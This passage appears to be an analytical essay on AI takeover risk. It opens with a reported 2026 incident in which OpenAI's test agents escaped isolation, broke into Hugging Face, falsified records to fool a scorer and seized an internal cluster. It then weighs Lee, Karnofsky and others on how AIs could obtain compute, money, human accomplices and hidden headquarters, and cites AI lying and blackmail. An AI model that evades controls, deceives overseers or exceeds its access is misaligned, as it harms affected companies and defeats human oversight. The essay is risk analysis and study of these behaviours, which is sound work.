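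Cotra and two other outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents evaded the controls that isolated them, and some tampered with the records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the test's automated scorer and only rarely to mislead people.

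In July, OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* explained the attack as a search for secret information that would help the agents cheat. That was right but incomplete, because the agents could already cheat. Within four hours of setting up their main channel, they had confirmed a method for working out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent the following days looking for a way to get past that check, and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from Hugging Face's private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

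Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Most agents gave several, including these:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
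| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully. They also relied throughout on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, even though copies of it had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The overall pattern is still fairly clear, because OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own review. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

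A small goal therefore led to a large attack. These agents broke into a company to confirm answers that were already right, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker gathered resources to recheck a correct count. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials are also some evidence that systems seek generally useful means without being told to.

The agents showed less interest in survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs or make them fail, because the results would help the others. Agents also pressed one another to accept such sacrifices. One agent that believed it could no longer pass wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If survival matters only as a means to a goal, an agent with no hope of reaching the goal has no reason to preserve itself, though it may still help others.

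Nothing that OpenAI or the investigators quoted expresses hatred of people or a wish to hurt Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others rejected particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

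The agents' attitude to Hugging Face resembled indifference more than malice. They knowingly harmed the company because it might hold something useful, while they were quite generous to one another.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also entered computing space that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. An account at another, unnamed service was also affected, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

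Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported any damaged equipment or injuries. The closest thing to a physical effect was an outage on July 4, before the attack, when heavy activity by agents overloaded a software service inside OpenAI. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. One agent obtained a key that could be used to restart or delete machines at Hugging Face. It decided not to use the key that way because of "huge ethical risks", but continued the intrusion. Restarting or deleting the machines could have disrupted a service that many developers use, but that would have been much less serious than damaging a power station.

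The agents also ran on computers that other people owned. Early on July 12, most of the attack's coordinators suddenly stopped, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The episode is strong evidence that agents can reach far through networks, but it gives little evidence of whether they could keep that access while people tried to remove them.

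### A warning or an accident

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the people who ran the test. He argues that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but that OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran the agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He expects more incidents of this kind if the companies carry on as they are, but describes the danger as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

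OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

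But stronger security would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then rewarded it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Researchers told Axios that stronger security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Newport's account of the negligence is convincing, but his confidence that the damage will stay limited depends on a separate belief that language models are nowhere near superintelligence, which the intrusion can neither confirm nor refute.

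In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack seems "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. Cotra had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. The figure is an impression of severity, not a probability, based on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long their projects lasted and how far they went to mislead the scorer.

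Cotra describes a takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden group of copies on the company's computers, which she thinks frontier agents will probably be able to do within six months. They would then weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. People would keep supplying the computers throughout. Eventually the agents could control how the company built its future systems, at a time when governments and armed forces might depend on those systems.

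Newport and Cotra can both be right about July. A company can be negligent with a technology that is also becoming more dangerous, and negligence is one thing that would give a hidden group an opportunity to act. Newport and Cotra disagree about what more capable agents would try to do.

The evidence on that point is mixed. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little use for a company once the test is over. When Hugging Face turned out to hold nothing helpful, one of the main organisers seemed to lose interest in it. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. But some passed on their notes before their time ran out, so their projects outlasted them. OpenAI also found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. A habit of gathering general-purpose power for a group that continues after any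 one member stops is closer to what Cotra fears than ordinary cheating is, though the habit could still disappear when nobody is setting tests.

Between July 13 and July 19, the agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrative control of a cluster of research computers, the kind of access a hidden group would need. OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to events up to July 13, and Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from the later break-in, so they could not examine what the agents wanted the cluster for.

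## Timothy B. Lee's argument from control of the physical world

The agents that broke into Hugging Face moved far through computer networks but damaged no equipment. Three years earlier, in May 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had published *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* in Understanding AI, a week after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lee found it entirely plausible that AI systems would learn to improve their own code and might overtake people, but he argued that even a superintelligence would struggle to turn access to computer networks into control of the world.

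Lee calls the opposing view singularism, partly after Bostrom's word "singleton", an AI or other entity that gains control over the world. Singularists think a superintelligence could kill everyone if it wanted to, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The Problem*, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

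Lee's argument against singularism has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Controlling the world takes labour, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI (one acting outside human control) would start with none of them.
2. Inventing a decisive weapon is not enough, because building it takes an industry, and the inventor may not control what the industry makes.
3. An AI could not recruit enough loyal accomplices, because people trust old friends, people like themselves and people they meet in person.
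4. Human power over nature comes mainly from large societies of specialists, so a mind cleverer than any human would not automatically have that power.
5. An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who keep its computers running, and robots cannot yet replace them.
6. Therefore, as long as people firmly control physical assets, a hostile AI will find it hard to do too much damage.

Lee therefore proposes a policy he calls physicalism, under which people should keep control of power stations, factories, weapons and robots, whatever AI systems want. He thinks this is easier than ensuring that no hostile AI ever exists. He also expects there to be billions of AI systems eventually, including some that terrorists, criminals or foreign governments have built to do harm. Better alignment would only make those systems follow their owners' wishes more closely.

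The point about workers applies to the AI's motive as well as its ability, but only if the AI needs to keep running. That may not always be the case, since some of OpenAI's agents accepted the end of their own runs once they saw no hope of passing the test.

### Ideas and industries

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could produce a new kind of bomb. He could not build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need help to build it and would struggle to keep control of it afterwards.

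The example strongly supports Lee's point about control. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition to restrain the use of the bomb against Japan, and it had no effect. But the same history gives less reason to think that the need for persuasion and secrecy would stop an AI. A letter signed by Einstein helped prompt the US government to act, and most of the project's workers did not know that they were building a bomb. So an AI might not need thousands of conspirators if a government already wanted the weapon. It would still need a way to take control of the finished weapon, which Szilard never had but an AI might have if the weapon ran on software.

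Lee considered a more direct route in the comments on Understanding AI, replying to Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI systems could gain enough power through digital channels. Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the working capacity of a million people. To build a large factory, it would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the CEO. Skilled workers would notice that they were assembling killer robots, and some would report it. Building on a deserted island would require ports and airports first, and small workshops scattered around the world could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war. This argument is convincing for an AI that tries to raise an army from nothing, but an established arms company already has its permits, and its workers would not find weapons suspicious.

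Lee's point about specialists answers the common argument that AI will dominate people as people dominate animals. Bostrom has used the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that this depicts helplessness without explaining how a machine's abilities would "become power over people who may oppose it". Lee does explain how human abilities became power. Some early civilisations grew large enough to support miners and metalworkers, who gave them better tools and weapons than their neighbours. Modern industry relies on tools ranging in size from oil refineries to electron microscopes, and making each of them requires other tools.

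This shows why a lone genius would be weak, but an AI doesn't have to be alone. Lee expects that millions of copies could soon be working as programmers, and copies can divide mental work much as people do. They would still need human specialists to do the physical work, and whether they could get that help depends heavily on Lee's claim about accomplices. The claim looks too strong, because someone paid for a small task doesn't have to be loyal or even know who is paying. One reader of Understanding AI noted that workers in an Amazon warehouse already take items off shelves at a computer's direction.

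### Why thinking faster may not be enough

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related argument in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticised a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, and argued that "not much" would happen the next day.

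Kelly's reason is that experiments take calendar time. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so tests on living things last days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the world it imitates, but people still have to check it against that world.

Kelly (2017) repeated this as the last of five objections to the idea of a superhuman AI takeover. Another objection, that nobody had evidence of exponential growth in AI ability, is weaker now that the length of task an agent can handle has doubled every several months for years. The point about experiments doesn't depend on that objection.

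Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since come true. AI systems now predict the structures of proteins far better than human experts, which Bensinger and colleagues cite as evidence that AI does not stop at human level. Those systems learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. They needed those experiments but did not need new ones, and an AI could look for other discoveries in existing data.

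An example that Lee borrows from Thomas Edison helps to show how much time intelligence can save. Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good filament for the light bulb. If the trials don't depend on one another, then:

Calendar time = (number of trials ÷ number run at once) × time per trial

Suppose, for illustration, that each trial takes a week. One workbench would need about 31 years, and forty workbenches would need 40 weeks. If a better theory reduced the list to 80 materials, forty workbenches would finish in two weeks. So a cleverer experimenter can save much time by choosing better trials and running them side by side. But building and staffing forty workbenches makes the project larger and harder to hide. Extra workbenches also don't help when each trial depends on the result of the last.

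### What Lee changed

Lee returned to the subject in November 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. His main argument was now about knowledge rather than physical assets. He argued that chess programs became superhuman because the rules are simple and both players can see the whole board, so more computing power always helps. Inventing a technology or running an organisation, he said, depends at least as much on knowledge that no calculation can supply.

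Lee compares an AI system to a physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they contain little that she doesn't already know. He therefore suspects that AI performance on many tasks will plateau around human level, a doubt he had not raised in May.

Lee considers it entirely possible that AI systems will eventually outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, which he calls the weak superintelligence thesis. He rejects the strong thesis, that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so quickly that it can take over the world, because knowledge, unlike computing power, doesn't transfer from one job to another. Rocket companies know most about rockets, so they will probably have the best AI for designing them, and armed forces are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. Lee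 draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people.

The dispersed knowledge Hayek described protects people only while its owners keep it from the AI. A company that uses an AI agent usually gives it the relevant files, and copies of the same model may work for thousands of companies at once. Competition between those companies would not necessarily stop the copies from communicating. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found ways to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them separate.

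Lee raised the problem of trial and error in an interview with Bostrom. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could search a huge range of possible structures and choose one that would work despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee responded with Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, but this doesn't answer Bostrom's point, because better designs might reduce the work required.

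A reader of Understanding AI defended the essay, writing that every simulation of a rocket launch relies on simplifying assumptions that only a real launch can check, and that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications. A critical reader replied that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, and that a hostile AI could still run some tests, as long as it needed few enough to outpace people. Both examples are sound. Engineers can trust their models of skyscrapers because they have a long record of how steel and concrete behave, but nobody has such a record for Bostrom's self-replicating nanofactories. An AI could therefore skip the most tests by staying close to existing technology, so an improved drone would be a more realistic danger than a swarm of nanobots.

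The later essay leaves out the argument that an AI needs its human workers, and it proposes no policies. In May Lee recommended a precaution, while in November he forecast that power would stay spread among many competitors. Physicalism is the more useful of his two ideas because a precaution may still protect people if the reasoning behind it is partly wrong, while a mistaken forecast does not.

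### The time traveller and the conquistadors

To show how little intelligence achieves without resources, Lee imagines sending a modern human back 100,000 years to live near a Neanderthal tribe. Even an expert on modern weapons would starve or be killed by the Neanderthals before making a gun.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses history to argue the opposite. He describes three conquests in which small European forces defeated much larger societies:

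| Leader | European force | Opponent | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at the landing, 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies; a smallpox epidemic |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at the start | The Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | A civil war, a plague, a captured emperor and allied Inca generals |
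| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | Local allies; somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |

Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of earlier conquests. They did not start with better information, since Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed.

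Kokotajlo stresses that he is not a historian. When readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's success, which involved no plague, is his best evidence that disease was not essential.

Lee's analogy fails because the traveller has no economy to join. The traveller knows how to make a gun but can't make one, because the Neanderthals have no metal, no laboratories and nobody to hire. A superintelligence would arrive in a world whose factories and specialists can make almost anything. Many of those specialists take orders by email, and it would speak all their languages. People would already be supplying its electricity, so it would start with the energy it needs to run.

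The conquistadors are also a poor match for AI because they brought steel, horses, guns and ships, all products of a specialised society. A commenter on Understanding AI observed that Europeans without these things would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. The conquistadors could also meet potential allies in person, and the Aztecs had no equivalent of switching off an AI. An AI would also have no past conquests to learn from, though Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for inexperience.

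His account of local allies still counts against Lee's argument, because Cortés did not need the lasting personal loyalty that Lee thinks an AI could not inspire. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés's local allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1. They fought because they resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later betrayed them.

Cortés and Pizarro also ruled for a time through captured emperors, whose subjects kept obeying them. An AI that governed through existing leaders would not need to kill its technicians or replace them with robots. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and the advisers end up as its real rulers.

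### Now and later

Lee concedes that an AI takeover would become more plausible if capable robots became common. In 2023 he thought robots might do a large share of physical work within a few decades. But he expected any takeover to be "a gradual, multi-decade process", which would leave people plenty of time to change course.

Lee makes a technical claim, that no AI can do without people as long as machines need them for repairs, and a political claim, that people will see this dependence ending and act in time to preserve it. Anyone can check the technical claim by looking at what robots can do. Lee offers much less support for the political claim.

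Some of Lee's proposals would require little sacrifice. He wants critical systems to run on separate networks with human operators on site, and humans to control drones and nuclear weapons. These measures would also help against terrorists and hostile governments, although he is reassured that past cyberattacks on infrastructure have done little lasting damage. Other proposals would require more sacrifice. For example, he suggests that if nobody can secure self-driving cars against hackers, governments may have to limit how many are on the road.

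Enforcement would be difficult too. One reader of Understanding AI suggested allowing repair robots only if an on-site operator controlled them. Another replied that inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot had a wireless connection, but could see whether it had human-level dexterity. This reader proposed banning dexterous robots instead. That rule would be easier to check, but it would give up much of what makes robots valuable, and every country would have a reason to break it.

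In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi describes Lee as a sceptic of the book's central arguments and expects people to put AI in charge without any pressure from it. A defender of Lee's position conceded in the comments on Understanding AI that people might lack "the foresight and discipline" to avoid this.

The protection could also fail before robots can do everything. If an AI needed ten million people to maintain its power and computers, it would struggle to pay or threaten them all. If automation cut that number to ten thousand, a single large company could employ them, and they would find it much harder to stop the AI by refusing to work.

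Lee's estimate of several decades is also in tension with his view of software, because if millions of AI programmers could rapidly improve AI systems, similar numbers could work on robot design. Kelly's point about experiments then matters to Lee's timetable, since engineers would still have to build each new robot, watch it fail and set up factories to produce it. The time left to change course depends on how quickly those physical steps can be done.

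## Holden Karnofsky's argument from digital influence

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a year before Lee's essay, that AI systems could make up for having no bodies even if they were no smarter than people. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to Clearer Thinking, now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models.

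Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside the question of motive. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and to consider what would happen.

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already imagined a superintelligence that gets people to build its weapons by ordering work from laboratories remotely. Karnofsky's systems can each do only what a skilled person could do from a computer at home. They win because there are so many of them, without the scientific leap that such weapons would require.

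Karnofsky compares AI systems to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming. But the inhabitants of another planet would run their own power stations, so the comparison leaves out AI's physical dependence on humans, which is central to Lee's argument. Karnofsky addresses that dependence separately, by describing how the systems could obtain computing power, earn money, recruit people and then hold property through those people.

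### How many copies

The numbers come from a difference in cost. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has trained one can run a great many copies on the same machines. Karnofsky measures computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations:

Total running time = computing used in training ÷ computing needed to run one copy

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

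That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing a transformative AI system would need. He assumes that one enormous training run produces the system in about 2036. His training figure is ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing available by then, and his figure for running the system is a tenth of her central estimate. He says that her central figures would give even more copies, but later.

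The formula gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies. If it took 100 days, they could run about 1.2 billion, which would use up the same total in 100 days. The calculation assumes that the chips work at full efficiency, that each copy does about as much work as a person, and that the owner uses the machines for nothing else.

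This arithmetic doesn't address whether the AIs would coordinate, which may be the most doubtful assumption. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies and governments would have their own AI systems, and replies that the total strength of AIs against humans is what matters. That is true only if the rivals' systems also turn against their users. Copies of one model might well cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but those agents all came from one company. If half of the world's AI systems stayed loyal to their users, they would largely cancel out the other half's advantage in numbers.

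### The estimate with 2026 hardware

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs, that is enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly a two-thousandth of his figure. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would be large enough to match his figure in a little under five years. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power have been growing according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it would take more than eight.

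But AI companies now own much more hardware than they use for a single training run. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Each H100 has a stated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, together they could run 300 million of Karnofsky's copies at once, which happens to match his number for 2036. In practice, chips serving a model reach perhaps 5% to 30% of their stated speed, which cuts the total to between 15 million and 90 million copies.

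The running cost is the weakest input because Karnofsky took it from estimates for a system that didn't exist. Epoch AI avoided using a running cost by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so the models' output equals that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and by that measure the output equals that of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

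Agents need more computing per token than chatbots because they work with long records of what they have already done. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could run a strong open model to generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million in response to very long ones. The lower rate is 43 trillion tokens a day, which would equal the work of 5 million to 54 million people if the model needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5.

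| Basis of the estimate | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example for about 2036 | 300 million for a year |
| His formula with the largest known training run | 160,000 for a year |
| His running cost on all AI chips in January 2026, at 5% to 30% of full speed | 15 million to 90 million at once |
| Tokens produced by OpenAI's models in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
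| Tokens from Nvidia's newest chips on long agent tasks, end of 2025 | 5 million to 54 million |

The last row is already out of date. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. So Karnofsky's picture of a workforce of AI copies as large as a country's looks reasonable, and such a workforce might exist well before 2036. The word "workers" overstates what the copies can do, though, because current models can do only some of the tasks in a job, however many run at once.

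The first step is for the AI to get hold of this hardware. Karnofsky suggests that it might rent servers by posing as a customer, have a human ally rent them, break into them, or deceive the company already running the AI. He worries in particular about a world that has developed human-level AI but uses hardly any of its computers to run it, which his colleague Carl Shulman described as "dry tinder everywhere". One escaped system could then multiply quickly on idle machines.

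AI chips no longer sit unused. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold. An AI that wanted a million chips would have to outbid paying customers or take the chips from people who would notice they were gone. But Epoch AI also says the frontier AI companies together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing, so there are many other owners an AI could rent or steal from.

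### Earning money

Anthropic has tested the second step on a small scale. In 2025 it worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that builds AI-run businesses, to put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which the weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

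Claudius remained easy to fool. It and its AI manager were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also announced that a staff member had been elected the shop's real chief executive, based on a vote it had no evidence for. Anthropic gave it no way to pay for anything without a human, and people stocked the shelves. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* bankrupted an AI vending business by persuading it to give away all its stock.

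Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said a year after the first vending machine opened that he doubted humans could do much better at running one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also quotes him saying that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. The company's larger businesses support this. Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, started with $100,000 in April 2026 and had $60,000 left by September, according to Slashdot.

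Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first two weeks, including $317 from a start-up to have a pastry renamed after it for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By mid-May Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, since it forgot what it had already ordered. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

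These results count against the idea that an AI could easily build up a physical business. They are weaker evidence about whether it could get rich, because selling coffee to ten customers a day is unlikely to make anyone rich. Karnofsky had in mind trading on financial markets, research and software.

Software is the best documented of these. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging by a human costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. At the least favourable of those prices, an AI that could sell an hour's work for $50 could pay for five more hours of running time. It could keep adding copies of itself until it ran short of customers or chips, or competition brought the price down. AI companies already sell this kind of work on a huge scale and keep the revenue. A rogue system could do the same work, but it would need a customer who didn't ask who was being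 paid, and an account that nobody else controlled.

### Hiring and persuading people

Andon Labs' agents have done better at hiring than at selling. According to PYMNTS, Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, read the applications, rejected candidates it considered underqualified, and hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. Luna hired two full-time workers in San Francisco. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay so that, in the company's words, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (quoted by Lichtenberg).

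One clerk in San Francisco sometimes ignores instructions from Luna, the AI manager. Luna mistakes an electrical cover for a loose coaster and keeps asking him to pick it up. He said "it's almost like I'm running the store" while the AI goes through a checklist, but he still called it a "decent manager", according to Slashdot.

Other sources have recorded worse behavior by Luna. According to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, Luna lied about what it had done in the store, monitored employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it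 out.

An AI may not need staff if it can pay people for single errands. In 2023, evaluators testing GPT-4 had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers helped the model with parts of the task, but getting the worker's help required neither loyalty nor a large payment. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people directly for physical errands, although in its early weeks many more people offered their time than agents had work for.

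In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs' human allies would have to do more than run errands, and some would have to know what they were involved in. Experiments on persuasion give only indirect evidence about whether AI could win them over. In one of the largest, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

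Chatbots have smaller effects on people who have already made up their minds. In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported on 2,306 Americans who discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

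Moving a slider in these studies requires no sacrifice, whereas an accomplice has to break the law or betray an employer and keep doing so in secret for months, while friends, family and the police might talk them out of it. In Hackenburg's study, well under half of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can turn a shift of opinion into the commitment an accomplice needs, so these experiments don't weaken Lee's doubts about loyal accomplices.

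By approaching many people, an AI could find the few who would agree to help, but it would also run a greater risk of being reported. Suppose it approaches a million people, and one in 10,000 agrees to help while one in 1,000 reports the approach. It would gain 100 accomplices and cause 1,000 reports. These rates are invented, but reports would outnumber recruits for any proposal that more people find alarming than tempting. An AI could avoid most of this risk by hiding that it is an AI, which is getting easier. According to Epoch AI, US adults can now pick out AI-generated images from recent models only 54% of the time, close to chance. Someone who insists on meeting in person would still catch the deception.

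### Property in other people's names

The last step is to set up what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a site where AI systems can run servers and factories without the risk of being switched off. The systems would give human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would use the proceeds to rent servers and buy land. Because people would officially own the site, the authorities might not recognise it as a threat. The systems might instead exploit security holes at the company that runs them and use its own data centre as the headquarters, while its managers saw only convincing reports of useful work. Karnofsky also considers threats against political leaders and chief executives, and a deal with a government for protection.

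A headquarters could then grow by earning more money, and could arm itself until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Andon Labs has built a harmless version of this arrangement. Its founders signed a three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and gave Luna a corporate credit card. Luna chooses the stock and the staff, while people hold the legal responsibility. So an AI can direct a physical business without owning anything, if the human owner wants it to.

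An accomplice who held land and other property for an AI could decide to keep it all. The AI could not sue, and it could hardly go to the police. It would do better with partners who expected to earn more by staying, for example because it kept supplying them with profitable inventions. It could also blackmail them, as models have done to a fictional executive in tests, but a blackmailed partner would have a strong reason to look for a way out.

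### Who can take it away

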